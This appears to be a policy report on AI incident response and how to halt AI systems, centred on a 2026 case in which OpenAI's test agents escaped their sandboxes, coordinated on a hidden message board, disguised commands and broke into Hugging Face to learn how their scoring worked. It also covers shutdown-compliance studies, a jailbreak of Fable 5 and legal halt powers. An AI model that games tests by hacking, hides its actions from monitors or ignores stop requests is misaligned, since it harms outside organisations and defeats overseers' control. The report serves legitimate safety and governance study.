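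The other two phases require more than a testing policy. For response and rescue, Zhang and colleagues propose that developers suspend or restrict access to a critically dangerous model, including for their own staff. Companies that rent out computing power could cut off a model that was copying itself. Recovery and reconstruction would consist of the post-mortems and exercises described above, along with changes to the developer's policy.

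The main weakness of this scheme is that a developer can decline to write a policy, or change it later. Eight of the twenty companies that had signed the Seoul commitments, including all three Chinese signatories, had failed to publish the framework they had promised. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause development if its safety measures were inadequate. Zhang and colleagues therefore want Chinese regulators to make such policies compulsory, along with tests for catastrophic risks.

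Chinese officials have already dealt with a smaller problem involving agents. In early 2026 an open-source agent called OpenClaw spread rapidly through technology companies and local governments. The national computer emergency team warned that the agent might misunderstand an instruction and delete emails or important production data, and central regulators restricted its use in government agencies and state-owned enterprises. The authorities could see where people were using OpenClaw, but a model being tested inside a company is much less visible to them, and the committee wrote its emergency guidelines for service providers.

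### Crisis powers agreed in advance

When an incident involves several companies or countries, somebody has to coordinate the response. *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (Wilkinson, Krasodomski and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the London policy institute Chatham House, proposes giving AI safety institutes a formal mandate and funding to respond to crises. It also proposes that governments give themselves emergency powers over AI, decide in advance which events would trigger them, and remain democratically accountable for using them.

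Wilkinson and colleagues base their argument on earlier crises, including the financial crash of 2007–08, the WannaCry ransomware attacks of 2017 and the COVID-19 pandemic. They conclude that governments do better after a crisis if they can use existing institutions, experts and monitoring systems. They also want technical tools ready in advance, such as procedures for shutting down models and distributing fixes.

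Agreeing on triggers in advance would let legislators debate emergency powers calmly, before a crisis, and would tell companies what to expect. Choosing them would be difficult, though. The crises in the Chatham House paper include frozen financial markets and autonomous weapons that cross a "red line". A government that set its triggers at that level would have no emergency powers in a smaller incident, but much lower triggers could give officials those powers every few weeks.

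The institutes are also far from able to do this job, since the American centre is tiny and AISI has no powers over developers. Developers might become more guarded with an institute that could take control in an emergency. A government could reduce that problem by having the institute investigate and advise while a minister held the emergency powers.

### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI was measuring the hacking ability of two models, GPT-5.6 Sol and a research model it did not intend to release. It used ExploitGym, a benchmark of 898 tasks in which an agent must exploit a software flaw. To measure the models' full ability, OpenAI had switched off the filters it uses for customers. The agents ran in sandboxes, which are isolated virtual computers, with no direct internet access. OpenAI intended the agents to work separately.

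The dates below come from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| May | During training, agents leave each other messages on a shared software server and use it to reach the internet. An internal team notices late in the month. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert about activity inside OpenAI's network. Responders trace it to an ExploitGym test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop. |
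| 4–5 July | The agents' activity makes the server unavailable. Responders discover that agents had taken control of it, and they shut it down. |
| 7–8 July | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests. Agents regain internet access and start a new message board. |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems. |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing whose model was responsible. |
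| 17 July | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face, as a customer, to ask whether its own data is affected. |
| 19 July | A new alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests. |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the break-in and informs Hugging Face. |
| 21 July | OpenAI tells the public. |

The alert of 27 June came two weeks before the break-in. Responders had found that agents were using the server as a message board and as a route into the network. An alert about hacking may have been easy to dismiss during a hacking test. When the server failed a week later, according to OpenAI, the leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its importance. Two groups of their colleagues had already seen it, one in May and one in June.

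On 5 July, responders rightly preserved the server's storage and cancelled the agents' credentials, and the next day OpenAI told the software's maker about the flaw that agents had used. But the responders repaired the server without dealing with the agents' reasons for attacking it. OpenAI later found that no model had ever solved 198 of the ExploitGym tasks. Those tasks made up 22% of the test but 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that couldn't complete a task as intended looked for a way to cheat, and they were back on the internet within about a day of the restart.

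Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) estimate in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used the new message board and sent more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. Agents gave each other assignments, and some took risks with their own tasks to get information for the others. A few refused to take part. According to OpenAI, one agent wrote in its reasoning that it should not harm real infrastructure, then went ahead after another agent posted "GO" and set a six-minute deadline.

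Published accounts differ on why the agents broke in. Hugging Face concluded that they wanted to steal the test's solutions. Wijk and colleagues, who could read the agents' reasoning, think they mainly wanted to learn how the scoring worked. The agents had already found a way to produce the correct answers, but they expected the scorer to check how they had got them. OpenAI's scorer did not check this, so the break-in did not raise their scores.

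Hugging Face noticed the attack because it uses AI to sort security signals, and several weak ones together pointed to an intrusion. *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026) reproduces part of the company's later timeline, which covers about 17,600 actions from 9 to 13 July. Most led nowhere. Hugging Face said the route that worked was "hidden inside the noise generated by the thousands of failed ones" (quoted in Constellation Research, *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility*). The agents reached internal systems, took credentials and downloaded private source code. The only customer content they opened was five datasets, apparently connected with hacking tests.

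Hugging Face fixed the weaknesses, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced credentials and told law enforcement. It published its first account three days after the last recorded action. The attackers had spread through its systems over a weekend, and Hugging Face also made sure that a serious alert reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

### How OpenAI found out and what it did

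OpenAI discovered its part in the break-in by accident. Its agents had turned to OpenAI's research systems from 13 July, and the alert of 19 July was about those systems. Nobody yet connected it with Hugging Face. OpenAI began stopping the tests that day, but its timeline shows an agent creating an administrator account almost five hours after the alert. Early on 20 July, responders removed 22 such accounts and disabled 311 storage areas that agents had used for messages.

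That day they also found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files and contacted the company. Hugging Face had already replaced two of the credentials during its own response, and had found the name of an OpenAI server in its investigation. Each company had part of the evidence, and they identified the culprit only after sharing it.

Containing the model took longer. By 23 July staff had reported that all work involving that family of research models was shut down, and the weights were locked, but OpenAI found and shut down one more version on 29 July. Even if a model is closed, its developer has to know where all the copies are running before it can shut them down.

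On 28 July, OpenAI (2026) updated its first disclosure to say that agents had used exposed credentials during the incident to enter four accounts on four other services, and that it was still notifying the services' owners. The update also corrected the description of the main model as "pre-release", because the model was a research prototype that OpenAI had never planned to release. The first disclosure did not mention the warnings in May and June, which are in the August report. Early accounts of an incident are likely to be incomplete, so a company should date its corrections and leave the original text in place.

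### What the outside investigators could see

OpenAI brought in the security firm CrowdStrike to check its main findings, and invited the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk and Cotra, from METR, and Greenblatt, from Redwood, spent six days at OpenAI over three visits. OpenAI had planned for two days but extended its invitation after the investigators raised questions about the data. The investigators ended up with about 1,300 transcripts, including the agents' unedited reasoning, and estimate that these cover just over 90% of the agents' activity on the message board from 7 to 13 July.

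Wijk and colleagues could not question the research model, which accounted for about 95% of the agents involved, because OpenAI had cut off access to it. They also had far too much text to read, so they relied heavily on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse the transcripts, although agents running the same model had taken part in the attack. It made errors and sometimes described an agent's deception too charitably, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them on purpose. In about 7% of the transcripts, agents had disguised some of their own commands. The cases the investigators found were small and obvious, but they are a good reason to keep logs where a model can't alter them.

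OpenAI could remove any non-public information from the report. The investigators say that it removed nothing important to their conclusions except where they noted it. METR took no payment, although OpenAI provided computing that the investigators valued at roughly $400,000. They also acknowledge considering whether their report might discourage other companies from inviting outsiders, and say that this affected some of their drafting decisions.

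Despite these limits, the report is strong evidence of how the agents behaved. The investigation's scope excluded OpenAI's response, the earlier incidents in training and the later attack on OpenAI's systems, so the report can't explain why OpenAI let the test continue on 27 June. The public has only OpenAI's account of its response, and OpenAI says it is still reviewing the practices involved. After an American plane crash, by contrast, the National Transportation Safety Board decides for itself what to investigate, and the airline can't edit the board's report.

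According to The Decoder, METR called on AI companies in late July to log incidents systematically and have independent researchers investigate the most serious ones, or at least review the company's own investigation. Companies could do this voluntarily, but a company that controls the scope of an investigation can leave out its own mistakes. A legislature could require outside investigations of incidents above a certain severity and let the investigator decide which questions to ask.

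### Other incidents and a lawsuit

According to METR, Anthropic had reported incidents similar to OpenAI's, in which agents escaped from sandboxes to cheat on tasks, and METR itself had documented dozens more across all the major AI companies. AISI, a government tester that knew about the danger, had the same kind of failure and paused its riskiest cyber tests as a result. These reports don't show how common such failures are, because nobody has published how many tests ended without one.

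The security expert Bruce Schneier asked why the US government wasn't charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American hacking law. He compared the case to the Morris worm, a program that escaped from an experiment in 1988 and led to a conviction. This case would be harder to prosecute because the law's central offences require intent and no person told the agents to break in.

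A civil claim can rest on carelessness instead. On 16 November California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026). OpenAI's reports may help the state, because in them the company describes the earlier warnings and concedes that some should have led to a quicker response. Other companies may decide to publish less after an incident, which is a further argument for requiring them to publish some of that information.

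### Starting the plan before release

The harm at Hugging Face began during testing, so a response plan that took effect only at release would have started too late. It would never have covered the model that did most of the damage, because OpenAI didn't intend to release that model. The agents also lacked many of the protections that a customer's version would have had. OpenAI later found that its standard public instructions and software could make a model more than 100 times less likely to attack outside systems during ExploitGym.

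Some safeguards have to be off during a capability test, but a monitor that only watches a model can stay on because it doesn't lower the model's score. Before July, OpenAI was already monitoring the written reasoning of models in many training runs and in most internal programming work, but not in these tests. OpenAI says its current system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in, but the company had improved that system knowing what to look for. Still, the agents discussed their plans so openly that a much cruder monitor might have caught them.

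OpenAI now requires this monitoring for all training and evaluation in which a model at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol uses tools. It is also setting clearer rules on who can stop a test and who can approve restarting it, and is building a system that ends a test if nobody answers an alert. In August, its largest planned run of reinforcement learning, a form of training by reward, was still on hold while staff checked the new safeguards.

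A public body with a crisis mandate might also have shortened the search for the source of the break-in. When Hugging Face published its disclosure on 16 July, an AI safety institute could have sent the technical traces to every frontier developer and asked each to check its tests. OpenAI might then have recognised its server's name before its agents took over one of its research clusters on 19 July. But the crises Chatham House describes are much larger than a break-in that exposed five datasets, so an institute whose powers applied only to crises of that size might have had no mandate to ask. The trigger for demanding answers from developers could be far lower than the one for emergency powers, and it would need to cover models the public has never used.

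## How an AI system is stopped in practice

Ten days after the alert of 19 July 2026, OpenAI was still finding and shutting down a version of the research model behind the Hugging Face break-in. A frontier model has no single off switch, because many copies run at once, customers reach them through several companies, and an agent may have left programs running on other people's machines. *Deployment corrections* (O'Brien, Ee and Williams, 2023), an early study of the problem, therefore proposed a range of measures that a developer could combine. The table lists measures from the mildest to the most severe. The times are rough estimates, measured from when someone gives the order, for a company that has prepared.

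| Means | Who can do it | How fast | What else stops | How service resumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slow the system | Developer or hosting company, often automatically | Seconds to minutes | Nothing, but ordinary users wait longer | Raise the limit in steps |
| Remove a tool or permission | Developer, host, or the customer running the agent | Minutes | All work that needs the tool | Return the tool to a few users first |
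| Suspend users | Developer or host | Minutes for known accounts | Products those users have built on the model | Check the users, then reopen their accounts |
| Return to an earlier version | Developer, or a host that kept the old version | Minutes if it is still loaded, otherwise hours | Features that only the new version has | Repair and retest the new version |
| Withdraw the model | Developer and every host | Minutes to hours, longer with many hosts | Every product that depends on the model | Retest, then return in stages |
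| Stop a training run | Developer or computing supplier | Minutes | Experiments waiting for the result | Restart from the last saved copy |
| Cut the power | Data centre operator | Seconds to minutes | Everything else on those machines, including monitors | Check the equipment, then restart, over hours or days |

### Choosing how much to stop

Slowing a system helps most when the harm grows with the amount of use. A developer can limit how many requests each user sends or how many applications may use the model. In an example from O'Brien and colleagues, a company discovers that people are using agents built on its model to destabilise a small country. It restores an earlier limit on hourly requests for everyone except approved customers such as emergency services. This limit would do little to stop someone who needed only one answer about a pathogen.

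Removing an agent's permissions is more reliable than telling it to stop. In July 2025, an agent on a coding platform deleted a company's live database although the user had asked it to pause changes, according to the World Internet Conference's *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026). The platform then separated live databases from development databases. An agent without write access to the live database can't delete it, even if it misreads an instruction.

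Developers can suspend only the users they can identify. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of controls on running models, describes the steps in Anthropic's usage policy, which range from slowing an account to suspending and then terminating it. *The Law of Stop* (Perez, 2026) recounts how the US government ordered Anthropic in June 2026 to cut off foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone. Better records would have allowed a narrower halt, but would have meant collecting passport details from millions of people.

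Going back to an earlier version works if the new version introduced the fault. The earlier version may have the same weakness, and O'Brien and colleagues advise withdrawing several versions if nobody can tell whether it does. Software that customers adjusted for the new model may also stop working with the old one.

Early withdrawals were easy because few people depended on the models. Microsoft removed its chatbot Tay after 16 hours, and Meta removed its science model Galactica after three days. Fable 5 had also been public for only three days when it was withdrawn, but it did not return until 1 July. Anthropic trained a filter to block the jailbreak that had prompted the order, then restored access in stages.

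Engineers save copies of a model during a training run. If they save one every two hours, an unplanned stop destroys an hour of work on average, so most of the loss from a longer pause comes from delay and idle computers. In August 2026 OpenAI announced that it had stopped reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) called this the first time the company had paused any part of AI development over safety.

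OpenAI was also restarting other research that it had stopped after the break-in. According to OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), the company had paused its frontier models in research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools that reached the internet. It soon opened a more limited and secure way to run code, then reviewed each project separately. It gave safety and alignment research priority for the new, more secure systems. A company that had to restart everything at once would face far more pressure to restart too early.

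Cutting power to the machines running an AI system erases their working memory, which investigators may need, and can interrupt service to unrelated customers. Disconnecting the machines from the network usually protects outsiders just as well and keeps the evidence. Deleting the model's weights hampers an investigation even more than cutting the power. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill before the U.S. Congress, would require a company that received a shutdown order to preserve the model's weights and operating records.

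None of these measures undoes what an agent has already done. Perez warns that stopping an activity at one point may leave it running elsewhere. In July one of OpenAI's agents took control of part of a customer's application on Modal, a cloud platform, and gained a base for later attacks. Switching off the model would not have removed that base. Responders also have to find the accounts, passwords and programs an agent has left behind, and they need help from the owners of the other machines.

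### The cost of delay

While people investigate and argue, the system keeps working. If it takes r actions an hour, the number of actions before a halt takes effect is

N = r × (t₁ + t₂ + t₃)

where t₁ is the time to detect the problem, t₂ the time to decide and t₃ the time to carry out the decision. Suppose a system takes 1,000 actions an hour, and the three delays are 6, 12 and 1 hours. It will take 19,000 actions before it stops. Cutting the decision to one hour reduces this to 8,000. Making the switch itself instantaneous, which is what people tend to imagine when they hear "kill switch", would save only 1,000.

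Slowing the system during the discussion works even better in this example. If staff limit it to 100 actions an hour as soon as they detect the problem, it takes 1,300 actions in the remaining 13 hours, in addition to the 6,000 it took before detection. The total is 7,300, and the managers still have their 12 hours to think.

The formula assumes a constant rate, but agents can start or recruit other agents. If activity begins at 1,000 actions an hour and doubles every d hours, the total after T hours is

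N = 1,000 × d × (2^(T/d) − 1) / ln 2

If the system's rate of action doubles every four hours, it performs about 150,000 actions before a halt at 19 hours and about 17,000 before a halt at 8 hours. The quicker decision prevents 88% of the actions, compared with 58% at a constant rate.

The number of actions a system takes is a poor measure of harm, since a thousand web searches may matter less than one deleted database. Even a halt within a minute may be too late for an irreversible action. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) proposes that people and monitors must be able to detect and stop any safety-relevant action faster than the system can act. If they can't, the operator should slow the system or hold back its outputs until the checks catch up. A bank could apply this by letting an agent prepare payments but requiring an employee to approve large ones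 before release.

OpenAI now aims to send an alert within 30 minutes after its monitors detect worrying activity, and staff then have another 30 minutes to rule out a false alarm. If carrying out the pause takes five minutes, a system working at 1,000 actions an hour would take about 1,080 actions in those 65 minutes, in addition to any it took before the monitors detected the activity. Monitoring at this speed takes substantial computing, which OpenAI estimates at about 20% of the amount used to run the monitored models.

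Faster detection would not have been enough in July, because OpenAI had let its tests continue after earlier warnings, as Casar (2026), a member of Congress, pointed out in a letter to the company. OpenAI aims eventually to automate shutdown for severe problems. O'Brien and colleagues favour automatic triggers for failures that spread quickly, and manual ones for problems that the automatic rules miss or that need careful thought. Since most alerts are false, it makes sense to automate measures that are easy to reverse, such as slowing an agent or cutting off its internet access. A person can then decide whether to withdraw a model that thousands of businesses depend on.

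### Asking the model to stop

In earlier tests, some models interfered with attempts to shut them down. Later work has found that most recent models usually comply, but none always does. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted stop requests into recordings of unfinished programming and computer tasks, and gave seven models a way to check that each request was genuine. The models failed to comply in 0.8% to 3.6% of cases, depending on the set of tasks. The highest overall rate for any one model on a set of tasks was 11.7%, for the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B.

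Compliance with stop requests depended heavily on whether a model could check who sent them. In a smaller set of runs without that check, Qwen failed to comply in 47.5% of cases on one set of tasks, and Fable 5's failure rate rose from zero to 23%. But a model that obeys real requests may also obey fake ones. When the researchers hid fake stop requests in files, Gemini 3.1 Pro, which usually obeyed real requests, stopped for 26 of the 32 fakes. Anyone who can plant a file could therefore switch off such an agent, perhaps one guarding a network.

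Some models' stated reason for continuing was to finish the job first. One treated a budget warning as a reason to hurry. These tests measured responses to a written request and did not test whether models could defeat a control outside the model. A request to stop is still useful because it lets an agent save its work and close files properly. But if 3.6% of 1,000 agents ignored it, 36 would carry on, so the operator also needs a way to cut off their computing and access without their cooperation.

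### Copies the developer can't reach

The developer of an open-weight model can stop its own service and take down the download page, but it can't disable the copies people already have. O'Brien and colleagues exclude such models from their plan because the restrictions would be "largely unenforceable". Companies that rent out computing power can refuse to run a dangerous model if they can recognise it, but this won't stop someone who owns suitable machines. If 10,000 people had downloaded a model and 99% deleted it on request, 100 copies would remain, and any of their owners could make more.

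Stolen weights are just as hard to recover. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte. Over a connection of 10 gigabits a second, a thief could copy it in

8 × 10¹² bits / 10¹⁰ bits per second = 800 seconds

or about 13 minutes. The thief would be finished before an alert that took half an hour. Limits on how much data can leave the servers buy time. At a hundredth of that speed the copy would take about 22 hours, long enough for somebody to notice and disconnect it. Once the copy is complete, shutting down the original does nothing to the stolen one.

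A closed model can also run in places its developer doesn't control. Customers can use Anthropic's models through Amazon's and Google's cloud services, for example. According to *Beyond Training*, Google has specific procedures for revoking access to certain models, including Mythos and Fable, while Amazon documents its ordinary process for retiring a service, in which it notifies customers and helps them move to an alternative. That process suits a planned retirement better than an emergency.

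The slowest host can account for most of the actions a model takes after an order to stop. If a model takes 1,000 actions an hour, hosts with 80% of the traffic might stop it after one hour, while another host, perhaps abroad and closed for the night, takes 24 hours to stop the remaining 20%. The model would then take 1,000 actions in the first hour and another 4,600 in the next 23. Developers can reduce this delay by agreeing with hosts on emergency contacts, response times and technical controls before they hand over a model. A foreign host may also need to know whether its own law allows it to follow the order.

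If a model escaped and spread across computers worldwide, only desperate options would remain. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI* (Vermeer, 2025), a RAND paper, considers shutting down the internet, disabling electronics with a high-altitude electromagnetic pulse, and releasing a specialised AI to fight the rogue one. None is sure to work, and all carry a serious risk of damage to everyone else. An internet shutdown would also cut off many of the people trying to coordinate the response. It makes far more sense to contain a dangerous model while a few known companies hold all the copies.

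### When a sudden stop is dangerous

Perez uses three examples to show that stopping a system gets harder as it becomes more complex and connected. Pressing the red button on an escalator is usually safe. Operators of a chemical plant must shut down equipment in the right order, because a pump they stop too early may be cooling a reaction. On a railway, stopping one train affects the trains behind it. AI agents can combine all these difficulties, and may also work around attempts to stop them.

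Imagine a hospital that uses a model to sort 60 scans an hour by urgency. If the model stops, the available staff can sort 25. The number waiting after T hours is

B = (60 − 25) × T

so an eight-hour halt leaves 280 unsorted scans, and one may show a bleeding brain. If the restored model can sort 80 an hour, it gains only 20 an hour on new arrivals and needs another 14 hours to clear the backlog. The hospital needs a fallback plan that says which scans go first, who will read them and which other hospital can help.

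O'Brien and colleagues suggest moving essential customers to a less capable model or to human operators. Exempting them from the halt is another option, but it can defeat the halt's purpose. In one of their scenarios, attackers use a leaked model to get around a closed model's safeguards. The closed model's developer considers keeping it available to trusted customers, but withdraws it from them too because the attackers could break into their accounts.

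A customer can switch quickly to a rival's model if it has tested that model beforehand. The switch may fail if both models have the same weakness, or if thousands of other customers switch at the same moment and the rival runs out of capacity. Wilkinson and colleagues warn that a simultaneous failure at the major AI providers could bring down systems from banking to food distribution. For the most important services, the fallback should therefore include something that works without a frontier model, such as older software or trained people with an up-to-date list on paper.

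Dependence can also grow unnoticed. A hospital may have enough staff to manage without the model in the first year of use but too few by the third. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* proposes that an operator that can no longer shut a system down safely should restore that ability before letting the system take further safety-relevant actions. Developers face the same problem. OpenAI expects models to do most of its security work soon, including defending against other models. A company that withdrew its best model in an emergency might disable its own defenses, so it needs a separate model for defense that it can keep running.

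### What standards and guidance require

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires companies to design high-risk systems so that the people overseeing them can override an output or interrupt the system with a "stop" button or something similar. The system must then halt "in a safe state". Perez points out that the Act doesn't explain what counts as a safe state. For a system that dispatches ambulances, it might mean that a human dispatcher has the current list of calls and vehicles rather than a blank screen. The article covers high-risk uses, not frontier models as such, and like the other high-risk duties it will not apply before December 2027.

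The 2025 version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework made preventing loss of control one of its principles, according to *Emergency Response Measures for Catastrophic AI Risk* (2025). Version 3.0, from September 2026, has a separate scheme for managing the risks of agents. The World Internet Conference report, which Chinese institutions led with contributors from other countries, covers how to stop a system in more detail. The report is expert advice, not Chinese law. If harm could be widespread and hard to reverse, it recommends keeping four options open: human takeover, reduced functions, a return to an earlier version, and shutdown.

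American proposals are similar. A framework from the University of California, Berkeley, calls for emergency shutdown, full activity logs and controlled permissions for the two most autonomous of its six classes of agent, according to PPC Land's *UC Berkeley unveils framework as AI agents threaten to outrun oversight*. The AI Kill Switch Act would require large providers to be able to stop a model and cut off users. Officials writing the detailed rules would also have to consider milder steps, including switching to a backup or an earlier version, and weigh the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure.

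Perez examined forty AI governance documents from the United States, Europe, China, South Korea and Vietnam, and found binding requirements on stopping an AI system in only seven. None fully explained how to coordinate a halt, what to preserve or when to resume. Stops also seem rare in practice. In the same study, two language models classified reports of 1,213 incidents in which AI had caused harm, and identified no stop in about 80% of them. Where agents were involved and a stop had been possible, the missing element was usually the technical ability to carry it out. The 80% figure is rough because published reports are an uneven sample and some may leave out a stop that did happen.

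Governments have also done little to prepare. The World Internet Conference report assessed 24 countries and found that fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for limiting what deployed models can do. It found clear gaps in emergency response and in exercises between countries.

### Rehearsing a halt

A stop button is useless if nobody presses it. In February 2026, a man's clothing caught in an escalator at a station near Boston, and for more than twenty minutes riders passed without pressing the marked stop button. He later died. Staff at an AI company may have better reasons to hesitate, since halting a system could cost millions of dollars and they may not be sure they are allowed to do it.

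*Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (Somani, Friedman and colleagues, 2025), another RAND study, found no clear thresholds for when a loss of control should trigger an emergency response. It recommends that developers write down how to escalate a warning, prepare fast and flexible containment measures, and practise regularly. It also warns that containment may fail if an AI system gains control of significant resources before anyone notices.

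Governments also need to practice responding to AI incidents. RAND's *Infinite Potential* describes an exercise in which participants played senior American security officials responding to a worldwide cyberattack by rogue AI agents. One of the main things they needed to do was establish who or what was behind the attack. A president who mistook a runaway model for a foreign government's weapon might retaliate against a country whose help was essential to stopping the model.

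Discussion exercises mainly test how people decide. A company has to use the controls to find out whether they work. It could withdraw a model from 1% of its traffic on a quiet morning, time each step and check that the older version loads. A hospital could spend an hour sorting scans without the model, with extra staff present. Each drill measures one of the delays in the formula, which the company previously had to guess.

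Drills should sometimes start at night, with the usual manager unreachable and one hosting company slow to answer. They should also continue through the restart, because people under pressure to restore service may skip a test or forget to cancel an old password.

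## Who may order a halt

A developer can stop its own model at any time, but a government needs legal authority to stop one against the developer's wishes. The United States has no general law giving officials that authority. In June 2026 they instead used export controls, which Congress designed to keep sensitive technology from foreign adversaries, and Anthropic took its two newest models offline the same night. *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Greenberg Traurig, calls this the first known use of American export controls on a particular frontier model.

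### What the power has to contain

English food hygiene law deals with a similar problem on a small scale. A council food officer who finds an imminent risk to health, such as sewage on a kitchen floor, can close the restaurant at once or ban the use of a single machine. The closure lapses after three days unless the council asks a court to confirm it, and the owner can contest it there. Once the council is satisfied that the danger has gone, it must certify this within three days, and the restaurant can then reopen. If the council doesn't go to court in time, or the court isn't satisfied that the danger existed, the council must compensate the owner.

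Anyone drafting a similar power over AI models has to settle the same points:

- the trigger, meaning the danger or offence that justifies a halt
- the standard of evidence, meaning how sure officials must be
- the decision-maker
- the scope, meaning which models, users and activities have to stop
- the time limit, after which the order lapses unless somebody renews it
- the appeal
- the conditions for lifting the order, so that the company knows what to repair

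Evidence is harder to judge for an AI model than for a kitchen, where anyone can recognise sewage. Few people can tell whether a jailbreak is dangerous, and many of them work for AI developers. The scope of a halt also matters more for a model, because thousands of businesses may depend on it.

### European and Chinese powers

Article 93 of the EU AI Act lets the European Commission request that a developer restrict a general-purpose model, withdraw it (stop supplying it) or recall it (take back or disable what customers already have). Although the Act calls this a request, a developer that refuses risks a fine.

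The condition for withdrawing a model is oddly looser than the condition for demanding new safeguards. The Commission can demand safeguards only if an evaluation has raised "serious and substantiated concern" about a systemic risk, while for a withdrawal the article requires only that the measure be "necessary and appropriate". The general EU principle of proportionality should still prevent the Commission from withdrawing a model when a safeguard would be enough.

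The Commission must give its reasons and normally allow the developer at least ten working days to respond, but in an urgent case it can act before hearing the developer's response. It can also negotiate and make a developer's promises legally binding. A developer can challenge a decision in the EU's courts, but the decision stays in force unless a judge suspends it. The Act sets no time limit on a withdrawal and doesn't require the Commission to explain what would end it. The power covers only supply to the European market, so a developer could keep using a withdrawn model in its own offices in California.

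In China, Article 21 of the Interim Measures on generative AI lets regulators warn a provider that breaks the rules and order it to correct the problem by a deadline. If the provider refuses, or the breach is serious, they can order it to suspend the service. These powers require a breach of the rules, which a dangerous model doesn't necessarily involve, but the rules' broad ban on content that endangers national security gives regulators wide discretion. Under China's general law on administrative penalties, a company can ask for a hearing before it is ordered to suspend its business. It can also challenge the order in court later, though the order usually remains in force during the case. The internet regulator can have others block a service offered from abroad. None of these powers covers a model that a company uses only internally.

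American states have not filled the gap in federal law. PauseAI UK's *Simple summary of AI Safety laws*, a briefing for British politicians, found no mechanism in the California or New York acts for halting a deployed model that is causing harm. California's legislature passed a related bill, SB 1047, in 2024, which would have required developers to build in the ability to shut a model down completely. Critics worried about the effect on open-source developers (Carnegie Endowment, 2025). The governor vetoed the bill.

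### The June withdrawal

In the spring, the White House asked Anthropic not to widen access to Mythos, a model whose hacking skills had alarmed officials, according to a Wall Street Journal report discussed in Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun*. Anthropic could in theory have refused, since no law supported the request. Dean Ball, a former adviser to the Trump administration, called the result "an informal, highly improvised licensing regime".

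On 9 June Anthropic released a new model in two forms. Fable 5 was for the public and had strong safeguards against use in hacking. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to selected organisations that would use it to defend computer systems. Researchers at Amazon then found a way around Fable's safeguards. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), they got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them.

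The government's order, a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick, reached Anthropic at 5:21 p.m. Washington time on Friday 12 June. It required Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign national access to either model, anywhere in the world, "until further notice". Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties but did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to a Bloomberg report in News Times, *Lutnick’s letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). American law can treat giving technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, so the order also covered Anthropic's own foreign employees.

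Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off access for everyone. The programmer Simon Willison (2026), who was running a script to record when access ended, lost access to Fable at 9:59 p.m., four hours and 38 minutes after the order arrived.

Company staff met officials over the following days. Members of the House from both parties wrote to the Commerce Department asking for the "standards, criteria, and evidentiary thresholds" behind its decision, and requested an answer by 26 June, according to the Office of Rep. Liccardo. On that day Lutnick lifted the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but only for organisations on an approved list. Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies* (2026) reports that the list had more than 100 organisations, all American. Foreign employees of these organisations and of Anthropic could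 use the model. Fable 5 stayed offline, and Lutnick kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

Lutnick withdrew the remaining controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day. His department had reassessed the "diversion risks now presented" by the models, meaning the risk of their falling into the wrong hands (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*). Anthropic had agreed to look for and address security risks, report malicious activity to the government, and work with it on procedures for these and future models. The department could reimpose the controls if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its promises (Sobhan, 2026, *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*).

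### Was the danger real?

The administration's case concerned both the model and the company. Officials feared that military or intelligence agencies in countries such as China and Russia could misuse the most advanced models, and the director of the CIA compared those models' capabilities to nuclear weapons. According to the administration, Amazon had told Anthropic about the jailbreak, and Anthropic had not responded seriously. If so, officials had reason to doubt that the company would fix the problem by itself. They also had to act before they knew how much further the jailbreak could go, and a state's hackers could have done a lot with an unrestricted Mythos-class model over a weekend.

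Anthropic disputed that the jailbreak was dangerous. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, described the jailbreak as essentially asking the model to read a particular codebase and fix its flaws. The company later reported that several less capable models could find the same flaws, and that every model it tested, including its own small Haiku 4.5, could produce the same demonstration. It still trained a new filter, which blocks the technique in more than 99% of cases but also interrupts harmless programming work more often.

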